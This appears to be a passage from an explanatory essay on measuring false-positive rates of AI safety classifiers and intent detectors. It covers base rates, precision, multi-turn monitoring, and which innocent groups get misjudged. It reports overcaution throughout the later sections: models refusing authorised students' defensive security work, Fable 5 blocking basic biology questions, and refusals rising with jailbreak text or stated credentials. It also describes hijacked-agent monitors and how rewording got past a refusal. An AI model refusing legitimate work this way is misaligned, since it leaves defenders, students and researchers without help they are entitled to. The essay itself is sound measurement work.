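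The 0.01% figure probably leaves out some innocent users whom the safeguards affected. Anthropic ran the test with Fable 5's classifiers and model switching active. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8, and if Opus answers, the test may not count a refusal. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure covers sessions instead of single prompts and includes correct triggers, so it isn't a false-positive rate either. But the safeguards could easily affect many times more innocent users than one would estimate from the 0.01% figure.

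Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would improve precision later. In September 2026, it reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model.

All these figures describe judgments about content, so none of them measures whether a classifier can recognise a hostile person. The training labels for the Constitutional Classifiers record whether an exchange contains harmful content that calls for refusal, whoever asked for it. Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 to block dual-use work, which could serve attack or defence. If the malware analyst asks for help with such work and the classifier blocks him, the block counts as a correct flag, although it would be a false positive if the classifier were meant to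 identify attackers.

The two definitions can give very different rates. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million queries, and 400 of those 500 ask for prohibited content. Its false-positive rate for content is about 0.01%. If half of those 400 queries came from researchers, students and others who meant no harm, the classifier flagged 300 queries from innocent people (these 200 plus the 100 that didn't ask for prohibited content), and its false-positive rate for hostility is about 0.03%. An operator who used the published content rate to estimate how often the classifier misjudges users would be too low by a factor of three.

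### Testing on the right conversations

A test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts can measure a detector's sensitivity, but it usually contains too few harmless prompts to measure a low false-positive rate. Those prompts may also be too easy to classify.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) shows how much the measured false alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts are tested. Its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven ordinary test sets. It flagged none of the primary-school maths problems in one set, but between 2.9% and 6.1% of the general instructions in another, depending on the model it ran on. A service whose users write general instructions should expect a rate closer to that range than to the average.

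Harmless prompts written to resemble attacks are even harder to classify. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared how often safety filters blocked harmful and harmless prompts. One filter blocked harmful prompts 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless prompts, but only 22 points more often than the hard ones. For another filter, the gap shrank only from 80 points to 71. The two filters look about equally good on ordinary prompts, so a security researcher would need the results on hard prompts to tell which is safer to use.

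In a better test, the operator runs the detector on a random sample of the service's own conversations, and reviewers read every conversation it flags. If attackers are rare, nearly all the conversations are innocent, so the number of mistaken flags divided by the sample size closely estimates the false-positive rate. Reviewers might have to read only a few dozen conversations out of tens of thousands. Measuring sensitivity requires a separate set of known attacks, because a random sample will contain very few.

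Even if the detector makes no mistakes in a test, the sample must be large to show that its false-positive rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent innocent conversations produce no false flags is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a tester who sees no false flags can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

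A detector that flags none of 3,000 innocent conversations could still have a false positive rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 false flags per million innocent conversations. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 innocent conversations with no false flags, or about 47,000 with one. A test with 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts can't rule out a rate of 0.6%, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

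The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. False flags tend to cluster on the same users, so 30,000 conversations from 300 people give much weaker evidence than 30,000 conversations from 30,000 people. The sample should include many different users, and the operator should report how many of them received at least one false flag.

A random sample will contain few look-alike users, innocent people whose requests resemble an attacker's, such as security researchers or students practising network defence. They need a separate test set, and the operator should report its results separately. Mixing them into the main sample would hide their error rate in the average or, if the tester added many of them, make the average overstate the error rate for everyone else.

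The scam detector that wrongly flagged 5 of 76 scam-like but innocent conversations is a useful model for this kind of report. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* breaks the errors down by category. Two of the ten conversations that began with a wrong number set off a false alarm, while none of the ten about bank alerts did. The breakdown suggests where to look for problems, but the groups are too small to rank. With no errors in ten conversations, the true rate for bank alerts could still be about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is only a good approximation for samples of more than about 30.)

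The people who label the conversations need to know the field. A general reviewer may think a user is asking for working malware code when a malware analyst would recognize a routine step in building a detection rule. If the reviewer makes the same mistake as the model, the test will count a mistaken flag as correct. Some conversations will remain unclear even to experts. *Let Them Down Easy!* told its annotators to label a request "ambiguous" if it could reasonably be read either way. An operator can do the same and calculate the false-positive rate twice, first counting the ambiguous users as innocent and then as hostile.

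The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a flag. *BioFirewall* found that the measured share of toxins caught changed by an order of magnitude depending on whether refusals to engage were excluded or counted as warnings. The same question arises when a chat assistant gives a vague answer or sends a request to a weaker model. If the rule penalizes suspicion, the tester should count every response that suspicion can trigger.

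### Why a stated confidence is not yet a probability

A model can also estimate the probability that a user is malicious. An estimate of 90% is calibrated if about 90% of the users who receive it are malicious. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models revise their beliefs under social pressure, cites evidence that language models can give calibrated probabilities when asked, although they often struggle with Bayesian reasoning. But calibration holds only for a particular mix of cases.

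Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 innocent conversations, and the model scores each one for the chance that it is an attack. It gives a score of 90% to 90 of the attacks and 10 of the innocent conversations. Of the 100 conversations with that score, 90 are attacks, so the score is calibrated on the test. On a live service where one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999,000 innocent conversations for every 1,000 attacks. If the model behaves as it did in the test, it gives the 90% score to 90 of those attacks and 9,990 of the innocent conversations. A user with that score then has a 0.9% chance of being an attacker.

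Asking the model several times doesn't fix this. Zhao and colleagues take repeated votes from their intent analyser and run it again unless one verdict leads by at least two votes. Voting reduces random variation, but if the model misunderstands what malware analysts do, it will probably repeat the mistake in every vote, so a unanimous verdict may show only that the model is consistent.

To turn the score into a probability, the operator has to check it against expert labels on real traffic. It can group conversations by score, have experts label a random sample from each group, and replace the score with the share that were attacks. If 2 of 200 sampled conversations with a score of 90% are attacks, the best estimate for that group is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The operator has to repeat this whenever the model, its instructions, or the mix of users changes.

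## Calculating the chance that a flagged user is an attacker

Suppose a chat service has a million conversations and 100 of them are with attackers, a base rate of 1 in 10,000, which is the low estimate for a consumer chatbot. The service's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the attackers and misses 10. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker then depends on how many of the other 999,900 innocent conversations the detector also flags.

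With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 9,999 innocent users along with the 90 attackers, and precision is 0.9%. At 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 innocent users, and precision is 8.3%. At 0.01%, it flags about 100 innocent users, and precision is 47%, so a flag is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. To reach 99% precision, the detector can make at most one false flag for every 99 correct ones. With 90 correct flags, that means less than one false flag in the million conversations, or a false-positive rate of about 9 in 10 million.

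The table repeats the calculation for services where attackers are more common. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

| Base rate | Attackers flagged per million conversations | Precision if the false-positive rate is 1% | Precision if it is 0.1% | Precision if it is 0.01% | False-positive rate needed for 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 9 in 10 million |
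| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% | 9 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 48% | 90% | 98.9% | 9 in 100,000 |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, at a fixed sensitivity, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of the base rate to the false-positive rate. If attackers are ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must be ten times lower to keep precision about the same.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives nearly identical figures for a hypothetical defence against callers who use AI-generated video or audio to impersonate someone. It too recommends giving precision for a range of base rates. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an operator who knows only that attackers make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations can say only that precision is between 8% and 47%.

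### Why an even mix misleads

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 innocent conversations. It flags 950 of the attacks and 50 of the innocent conversations, so its sensitivity is 95%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95%. On the service with 100 attackers in a million conversations, the same detector flags 95 attackers and 49,995 innocent users, so its precision is about 0.2%. The seller could advertise 95% precision and be reporting the test accurately, but that figure would not apply to this service.

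Published tests often use mixes like this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. In the test sets that mixed attacks with innocent sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

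Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors, one of which scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen innocent session about 88% of the time. This measure, called AUROC, doesn't change with the base rate. When 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

Precision also depended on the type of innocent session. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary ones and 38.7% of those designed to be difficult. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A reviewer therefore needs to know what kind of innocent users a precision figure is based on, as well as how many.

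### How strong the evidence must be

For a single user, Bayes' rule is easier to apply in terms of odds. On the example service there is one attacker for every 9,999 innocent users, so the odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 9,999 before any evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears with attackers than with innocent users. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The rule is then a single multiplication:

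odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A flag with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 90. It raises the odds that a user is an attacker from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or about 1:111, which is the 0.9% probability in the table.

To be 99% sure that a user is an attacker, the operator needs odds of 99 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 9,999, that requires a likelihood ratio of 99 × 9,999, or 989,901. The evidence has to be almost a million times more common among attackers than among innocent users. Even a 50% chance requires a ratio of 9,999. A detector can be good by ordinary standards and still fall far short of this, which is why *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that a user who sets off an alarm is not necessarily more likely to be a hacker than to be a normal user.

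Detectors in published tests have had much lower likelihood ratios. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for planted instructions, reports that one detector's precision is 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack, 43.1% at one in a hundred and 7.0% at one in a thousand. All three figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75, which would give a precision of 0.7% at one in 10,000.

Suspicious wording alone is much weaker evidence. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, scored conversations using a fixed list of risky words and phrases. At the lowest threshold, this method flagged 59.3% of unsafe conversations and 50.0% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. At the strictest threshold, it flagged 18.1% and 4.9%, a ratio of 3.7, which would raise the chance that a user is an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,700. Wording may be a better guide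 in ordinary traffic, because many of the harmless conversations in this test were written to resemble the unsafe ones.

A likelihood ratio also depends on the conversations used to measure it. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor published by Meta that uses a language model to check whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of innocent ones in one collection, a ratio of about 23. In another collection, it flagged 87.4% of hijacked sessions and 31.3% of innocent ones, a ratio of about 2.8.

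A detector that flags no innocent sessions in a test may still have too high a false alarm rate. One detector in the same study, which relied on word frequencies, caught 76% of attacks and flagged none of 825 innocent sessions. But a sample of that size can establish a likelihood ratio of only about 170, thousands of times less than the example requires. The detector had also learned quirks of how the sessions were generated, and its scores on a different collection of sessions were no better than chance.

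### Long conversations

In the table, the detector judges each conversation once. Many systems instead check every turn and flag the conversation if any turn looks hostile. If each turn of an innocent conversation has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 30 turns is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%.

If all the conversations on the example service ran to 30 turns, the detector would flag about 29,600 innocent users. Precision would be 0.3% instead of the 8.3% that the operator might expect from a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With the extra turns, the detector could catch at most 10 more of the 100 attackers. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1% for a whole conversation, the rate per turn would have to be about 1 in 30,000.

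*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of emotional conversations, counted most of its classifiers as triggered if any message in a conversation triggered them. The paper notes that this biases the results for long conversations and proposes a correction, which scores each conversation by the probability that a random selection of a fixed number of its messages would include a flagged one. If 1 message in 30 is flagged and the selection is 10 messages, the conversation scores one third instead of 1. This is reasonable for comparing groups of users, but a security rule can't discount flags this way, because the one flagged message may be the real attack.

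Assuming that errors on separate messages are independent overestimates how many conversations will contain at least one error. Subramanian and colleagues ran their own system on 587 harmless conversations that were meant to be hard to classify. It wrongly marked 19.8% of the users' messages as evidence of an unsafe conversation. With about six user messages per conversation, independent errors would have affected roughly 75% of the conversations. The errors actually affected 42.2%, with an average of nearly three wrongly marked messages in each affected conversation.

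Suppose false flags cluster in the same way in the example service. 1% of innocent users are malware analysts or do similar work, each of their turns has a 10% chance of a false flag, and no other innocent user is ever flagged. The average false-flag rate is still 0.1% per turn, but over 30 turns the detector flags only about 1% of innocent users instead of 3%. All of them are analysts or similar users, who each have a 96% chance of being falsely flagged in a 30-turn conversation. An operator who looks only at the total would see an improvement, even though the service is almost unusable for analysts.

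Longer conversations don't necessarily lead to more false flags. The scam detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* had a false-positive rate of 3.2% on conversations of up to eight turns and 2.7% overall, with no clear rise in longer ones. But it produced only four false positives, so the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

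The false alarm rate of systems that add up risk over a conversation can also depend heavily on how their thresholds are set. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several on about 1,000 ordinary conversations, after setting each threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a separate benchmark. One system flagged 11.6% of the ordinary conversations, but 20.0% when its threshold was set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Two other systems flagged none in either case.

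### Why suspicious cues cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several cues can overstate the chance that a user is an attacker if the cues tend to occur together. Suppose a conversation is about malware, uses attackers' vocabulary and becomes steadily more specific. Each of these cues appears in 90% of attackers' conversations and 1% of innocent ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 90. Multiplying the three ratios gives 729,000, which makes the chance that the user is an attacker appear to be 98.6%.

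That calculation assumes that the cues are independent among innocent users, so that only about one innocent conversation in a million would contain all three. But a malware analyst produces all three because of his job. If the same 9,999 innocent users account for every innocent appearance of each cue, then 9,999 innocent conversations contain all three, along with at most 90 attackers' conversations. The chance that a user who shows all three cues is an attacker is then at most 0.9%, no higher than after the first cue alone.

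Even slight dependence between the cues greatly lowers the chance that a flagged user is an attacker. If just 100 innocent conversations in the million contain all three cues, that chance falls from 98.6% to at most 47%.

The operator should weigh each cue by what it adds once the earlier ones are known. If the first cue is that a user discusses malware, the likelihood ratio for vocabulary should compare attackers who discuss malware with innocent people who discuss malware. Both groups use words like "payload", so the ratio will be close to 1. A useful second cue separates attackers from innocent analysts, and the operator can find one only by testing on people like those analysts.

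Detecting deception between people has the same problem. Ho and colleagues propose three kinds of warning sign in a call: a false claim of identity or authority, incoherent conversation, and pressure tactics. A caller's refusal to let the listener verify his identity can count as all three, so Ho and colleagues describe the signs as complementary evidence, "not a scoring system".

They also suggest checking only the moments when a person could do something costly, such as approve a large payment, because attacks make up a larger share of those moments. A chat service might similarly run the detector only on conversations about malware. Suppose there are 10,000 of these and they include 50 of the 100 attackers, so the base rate rises to 1 in 200. If the detector kept its average false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag 45 attackers and 10 innocent users, and precision would be 82%. But if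 900 of the 1,000 users it wrongly flagged across the whole service were discussing malware, it would still flag all 900, and precision would be less than 5%. All the selected conversations are about malware, so a detector that reacts mainly to the topic can do little to tell the attackers from the innocent users.

A monitor can account for dependence between turns by treating the conversation as a single sequence. *E-valuator* (2025), by Sadhuka and colleagues, uses this approach to detect when an AI agent is failing at a task. After each step, the method compares how probable the agent's sequence of scores so far is among failed attempts and among successful ones. The same comparison between attackers and innocent users would give a likelihood ratio for the conversation so far, updated after each turn.

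*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains how to choose the threshold. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 1/α, at most a share α of successful attempts will ever trigger it, no matter how many steps they take. A threshold of 1,000, for example, limits false alarms to 0.1%. This guarantee is exact only if the probabilities are right, and in practice they have to be estimated. In the *E-valuator* experiments, a related method exceeded its false-alarm limit on two datasets, probably because of estimation errors. *E-valuator* allows for such errors and stayed within its limit.

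A monitor can flag only a small share of innocent conversations and still have low precision. On the example service, a monitor that flags 0.1% of innocent conversations and catches 90% of attackers has a precision of 8.3%.

### When evidence is decisive

Some evidence seems strong enough to make the base rate irrelevant. Suppose a user gives his neighbour's full name, writes that he is going to poison her on Friday, and asks which substance a hospital would fail to detect. It would be absurd to dismiss the threat because only one user in 10,000 is an attacker.

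Bayes' rule supports this reaction if innocent people almost never write such things. Suppose 5 of the 100 attackers state a plan this openly. If about one innocent conversation in 20 million contains a similar statement, a user who makes one has a 99% chance of being an attacker. If 5 innocent conversations in a million contain one, the chance is 50%, and if 20 do, it is 20%. The calculation doesn't depend on how alarming the statement sounds. Because most attackers don't announce their plans, a handful of innocent people writing the same words can make the evidence inconclusive.

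Innocent users may look like attackers when they are writing fiction. A crime novelist may write a poisoner's message in the first person and forget to mention the novel. *Peak + Accumulation*, a detector for attacks spread over several turns, wrongly flagged 121 conversations, and its error analysis attributes these errors to role play, creative writing and ordinary discussion of what AI can do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* instructed its classifier to ignore the content of any story that a user wanted help writing. A model that judges users needs a similar instruction, though an attacker can also claim to be writing a novel.

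People who test a model's safety imitate attackers most convincingly, because they are trying to send what an attacker would send, and they may send it hundreds of times. An operator can exclude its own testers by account and search for messages copied from published test sets, but it can't recognise a user who just wants to see whether the model will refuse. Jokes are usually easier to identify, because someone who jokes about killing his brother over a pizza is unlikely to go on to ask about lethal doses.

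A follow-up question about doses is therefore strong evidence that the user isn't joking. It is weaker evidence that the user isn't writing fiction, since some novelists want the details to be right, and it does almost nothing to rule out a tester who is acting out the whole attack. Evidence from outside the conversation can help more, though a chat model usually has no access to it. For example, if the neighbour exists and has reported threats from this user, the user is much less likely to be writing a novel or running a test.

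In computer security, even a named target may be weak evidence that a user is an attacker. A criminal might name a company's server and say he plans to break into it on Friday, but a penetration tester also has to name the server, and may have agreed on that date with the company.

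## Finding out which innocent users get misjudged

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a chat service's innocent users are security professionals, and that its detector wrongly flags 12% of them but only 0.05% of everyone else. Among a million innocent users, the detector flags 1,200 of the 10,000 security professionals and 495 of the other 990,000 people. The professionals make up 1% of these users but receive about 71% of the false flags.

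The false-positive rate is 0.17% on average but 12% for security professionals. If there are also 100 attackers and the detector catches 90 of them, a flagged user is 13 times as likely to be an innocent security professional as an attacker.

Halving the error rate for security professionals would remove 600 false flags, compared with about 250 for everyone else. But the operator has to identify the group first. A random sample of 500 users would include only about five security professionals, and the detector would probably flag one or none of them. In a sample of 500 professionals, it would flag about 60, enough to estimate the group's false-flag rate at roughly 9% to 15%.

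To find out which groups of innocent users a model misjudges, some researchers collect requests from people whose purpose they already know. Others send a model the same request several times and change only the description of the user.

### Security defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI models, analysed 2,390 requests from people they knew to be innocent. The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students all had permission to do this work.

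The models nevertheless refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to a break-in, and none about analysing logs.

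The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests that contained any of eleven attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% for the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues describe the two sets of requests as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted the students' own requests by keyword, so the ones with attack words may also have asked for riskier things.

Most of the refused requests contained none of these words. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained one, and that these account for about one refusal in eight. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A predictor that used only attack words and statements of permission ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that used a numerical representation of the whole request did so 83% of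 the time. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by deleting a few words from a filter.

The refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues used software that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list. The list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", either of which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a check of 200 replies, the software counted 50% as refusals and human reviewers counted 35%, so Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. The 12.2% also includes vague answers and deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, but Campbell (2026) describes all of it as outright refusal in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale's website.

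Refusal is also only a proxy for judging someone hostile, since a model can refuse without judging the student at all. The 12.2% refusal rate therefore isn't the share of defenders whom a model would take for attackers. The refusal rates for each task are more useful because they suggest where to look first when testing a model that does judge its users.

When a model refuses a request in the middle of a break-in, defenders lose time, and they can't always stop to rephrase. Attackers have also triggered safeguards to stop AI tools from analysing malware, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

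### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

The models in Scale's study are long out of date, but security researchers made similar complaints about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had said at launch that it would tell users whenever the safeguards sent a request to Opus 4.8. A day later, the TechCrunch article *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) collected reactions. Valentina Palmiotti complained that Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded. He suspected that any word related to cybersecurity set off the safeguards.

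These anecdotes can't supply an error rate. Suiche's explanation also conflicts with a small test. The unsigned and unreviewed *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, and the safeguards blocked none of the 15 about computer security, which must have been full of security vocabulary. With only 15 questions, the true block rate could still be as high as 18%, and exam questions are very different from requests for code, so Suiche may have accurately reported what happened to him but misjudged the cause.

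The same test supports the complaints about biology. The safeguards blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 virology questions. They also blocked 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject.

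Journalists had similar results. According to Silicon Canals, The Verge and Business Insider found that questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer went to Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals also mentions a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling who reported that the safeguards reacted in Claude Code when the only input was "Hello". That case is harder to interpret because a coding tool can send a model information about the project along with the user's message, so the classifier may have reacted to something other than the greeting.

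The best documentation of the biologists' complaint is Anthropic's own *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). The company wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives. It has since retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

The gains behind that average also differed between groups. Students and patients with everyday questions gained the most from the change, and doctors and nurses gained some help with clinical tasks. Professional biologists gained little, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

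Security researchers also got some relief in September, when Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the new model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change, as Anthropic now lets users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A company can therefore reduce false positives by permitting more, even if its classifier is no better at recognising innocent users.

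Fable's safeguards for biology and security sorted requests by topic, so blocking a biologist did not imply an accusation. Users could also see these safeguards, so complaints could start within a day. Users got no notice of the hidden limits on AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic soon abandoned those limits.

### Students, novelists and curious users

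Students may have fared worse than virologists under Fable's first biology safeguards, judging by the exam questions. The participants in Scale's study were students too. Someone learning a subject asks many basic questions about how dangerous things work.

Unlike an analyst, a curious reader who saw malware in the news has no professional reason to offer for asking about it. There is little direct evidence about such users. Most research on mistaken refusals studies harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, regardless of who sends them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which a programmer might ask to stop a program written in Python. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse more requests like this one.

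At least one documented case involves fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tests AI tools on interactive story design tasks, such as writing dialogue, inventing characters and building puzzles. Fable 5 refused four of the benchmark's harmless story-design prompts as prohibited cyber content. Four refusals can't show how often novelists run into this problem, but an operator who checks fiction only against filters for violence or sex could miss it.

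People who test a model's limits send real jailbreaks. If the operator defines attackers by criminal intent, though, someone who pastes a jailbreak above a harmless question is innocent.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*. They took 1,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and put a standard jailbreak in front of each, telling the model that it was in "developer mode" and had no restrictions. Some of the four small open models they tested then refused far more of the prompts, while others hardly changed. The prompts were otherwise unchanged, so the extra refusals are a reaction to the apparent attempt to get round the rules, which makes them closer to a judgment about the user than most refusals are.

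### Language, dialect and identity

Researchers have found many differences in how language models treat people from different groups, but there is little evidence that the models suspect some groups of being attackers.

The most suggestive result comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested three models on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a short, invented biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from users described as having little education and not being native English speakers, compared with 3.61% with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

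Many of Claude's refusals seem to have been condescending rather than suspicious. In one, Claude declined because the terminology was too technical for someone from a small village. Claude also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, weapons and drugs from less educated users from Iran or Russia, which does look like suspicion. But it refused the same users' questions about female health and Judaism too, which fear of an attack can't easily explain.

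In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had the small open model Gemma 3 12B complete fragments of Wikipedia text. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user introduced himself as a Black man than when he introduced himself as white. However, they counted any failure to complete the text as a refusal, and only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Users who introduced themselves as white received 15 of the 38 explicit refusals, more than any other group.

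Haq and Saldías also found far fewer refusals when a prompt was in dialect and didn't mention race. The absence of an introduction explains much of this difference, though they attribute it to the dialect. There were 630 evasions when the user said he was Black, compared with 116 for prompts in African American English and 95 for prompts in standard English with no introduction.

Other work suggests that the choice of model matters more than identity. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10% of the time. The persona mattered less in more capable models, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated its effect. However, they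 asked the models to adopt the personas, not to judge users with those identities.

Even an identity with no link to danger can affect how often a model refuses a user. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), ChatGPT refused requests for censored information 5% more often when users claimed to support the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, than when they claimed to support the Philadelphia Eagles. Chargers fans were refused most often in every category, and this gap overstates the typical effect because it compares the extremes of 32 teams. Still, the finding suggests that an operator can't list in advance every trait that might matter.

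Research on language and dialect mostly concerns harmful content rather than hostile users, and it finds that filters both block harmless text and miss harmful text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one text filter for image generators blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than in standard American English, while another filter missed more toxic prompts in dialect. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared safety classifiers on African languages and English, and found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss more harm in the African languages, while others flagged too much.

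A low false-positive rate for a language can be a bad sign, because a detector that hardly understands the language may flag almost nothing in it, innocent or hostile. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five open moderation systems with native speakers in eleven languages, testing how well each could separate harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Sabadin and colleagues warn that if an operator reports only false positives, the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated. To compare languages fairly, an operator has to run the same innocent requests and the same known attacks in each, and report the rates of both false positives and missed attacks.

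### When users state their credentials

In Scale's study, models refused innocent students more often when they explained that their work was authorised. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by stating that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50.0% of requests that both mentioned authorisation and contained an attack word, compared with 28.7% of those with an attack word alone. However, the published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both, so the 50.0% represents about five refusals.

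These differences could arise because students mentioned their authorisation when they were asking for something risky. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from requests but kept the task, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If they reran only those, some of the drop would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary and retrying a refused request can only lower the number of refusals.

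In the published example, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train the team for a competition try-out. Llama refused. When the request was rewritten to ask for the same tool for a "cybersecurity challenge" that would improve the team's skills, Llama answered in full. Both versions described a practice exercise, so a small change in wording made the difference. According to Campbell, describing damage that had already happened seemed to help a little, but not if the request also contained attack words or a claim of authorisation.

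Kucherenko and colleagues found a similar effect with lawyers. To their harmless prompts, they added a sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. Refusals rose in three of the four models, while the fourth, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything. Apertus, an open model, refused 4 of 200 prompts on sexual topics without the added sentence and 34 when the user claimed to be a lawyer. With the supreme-court sentence, its refusals of prompts about violence rose from 3 to 64 in French but only from 1 to 2 in German. In a small test with 30 real legal documents in English, Llama 3.1 refused 3 without the sentence and 16 with it.

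Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers use false ones in jailbreaks. That distrust would make sense if attackers claim authorisation more often than innocent users do, but we can't tell from either study, because neither included attackers.

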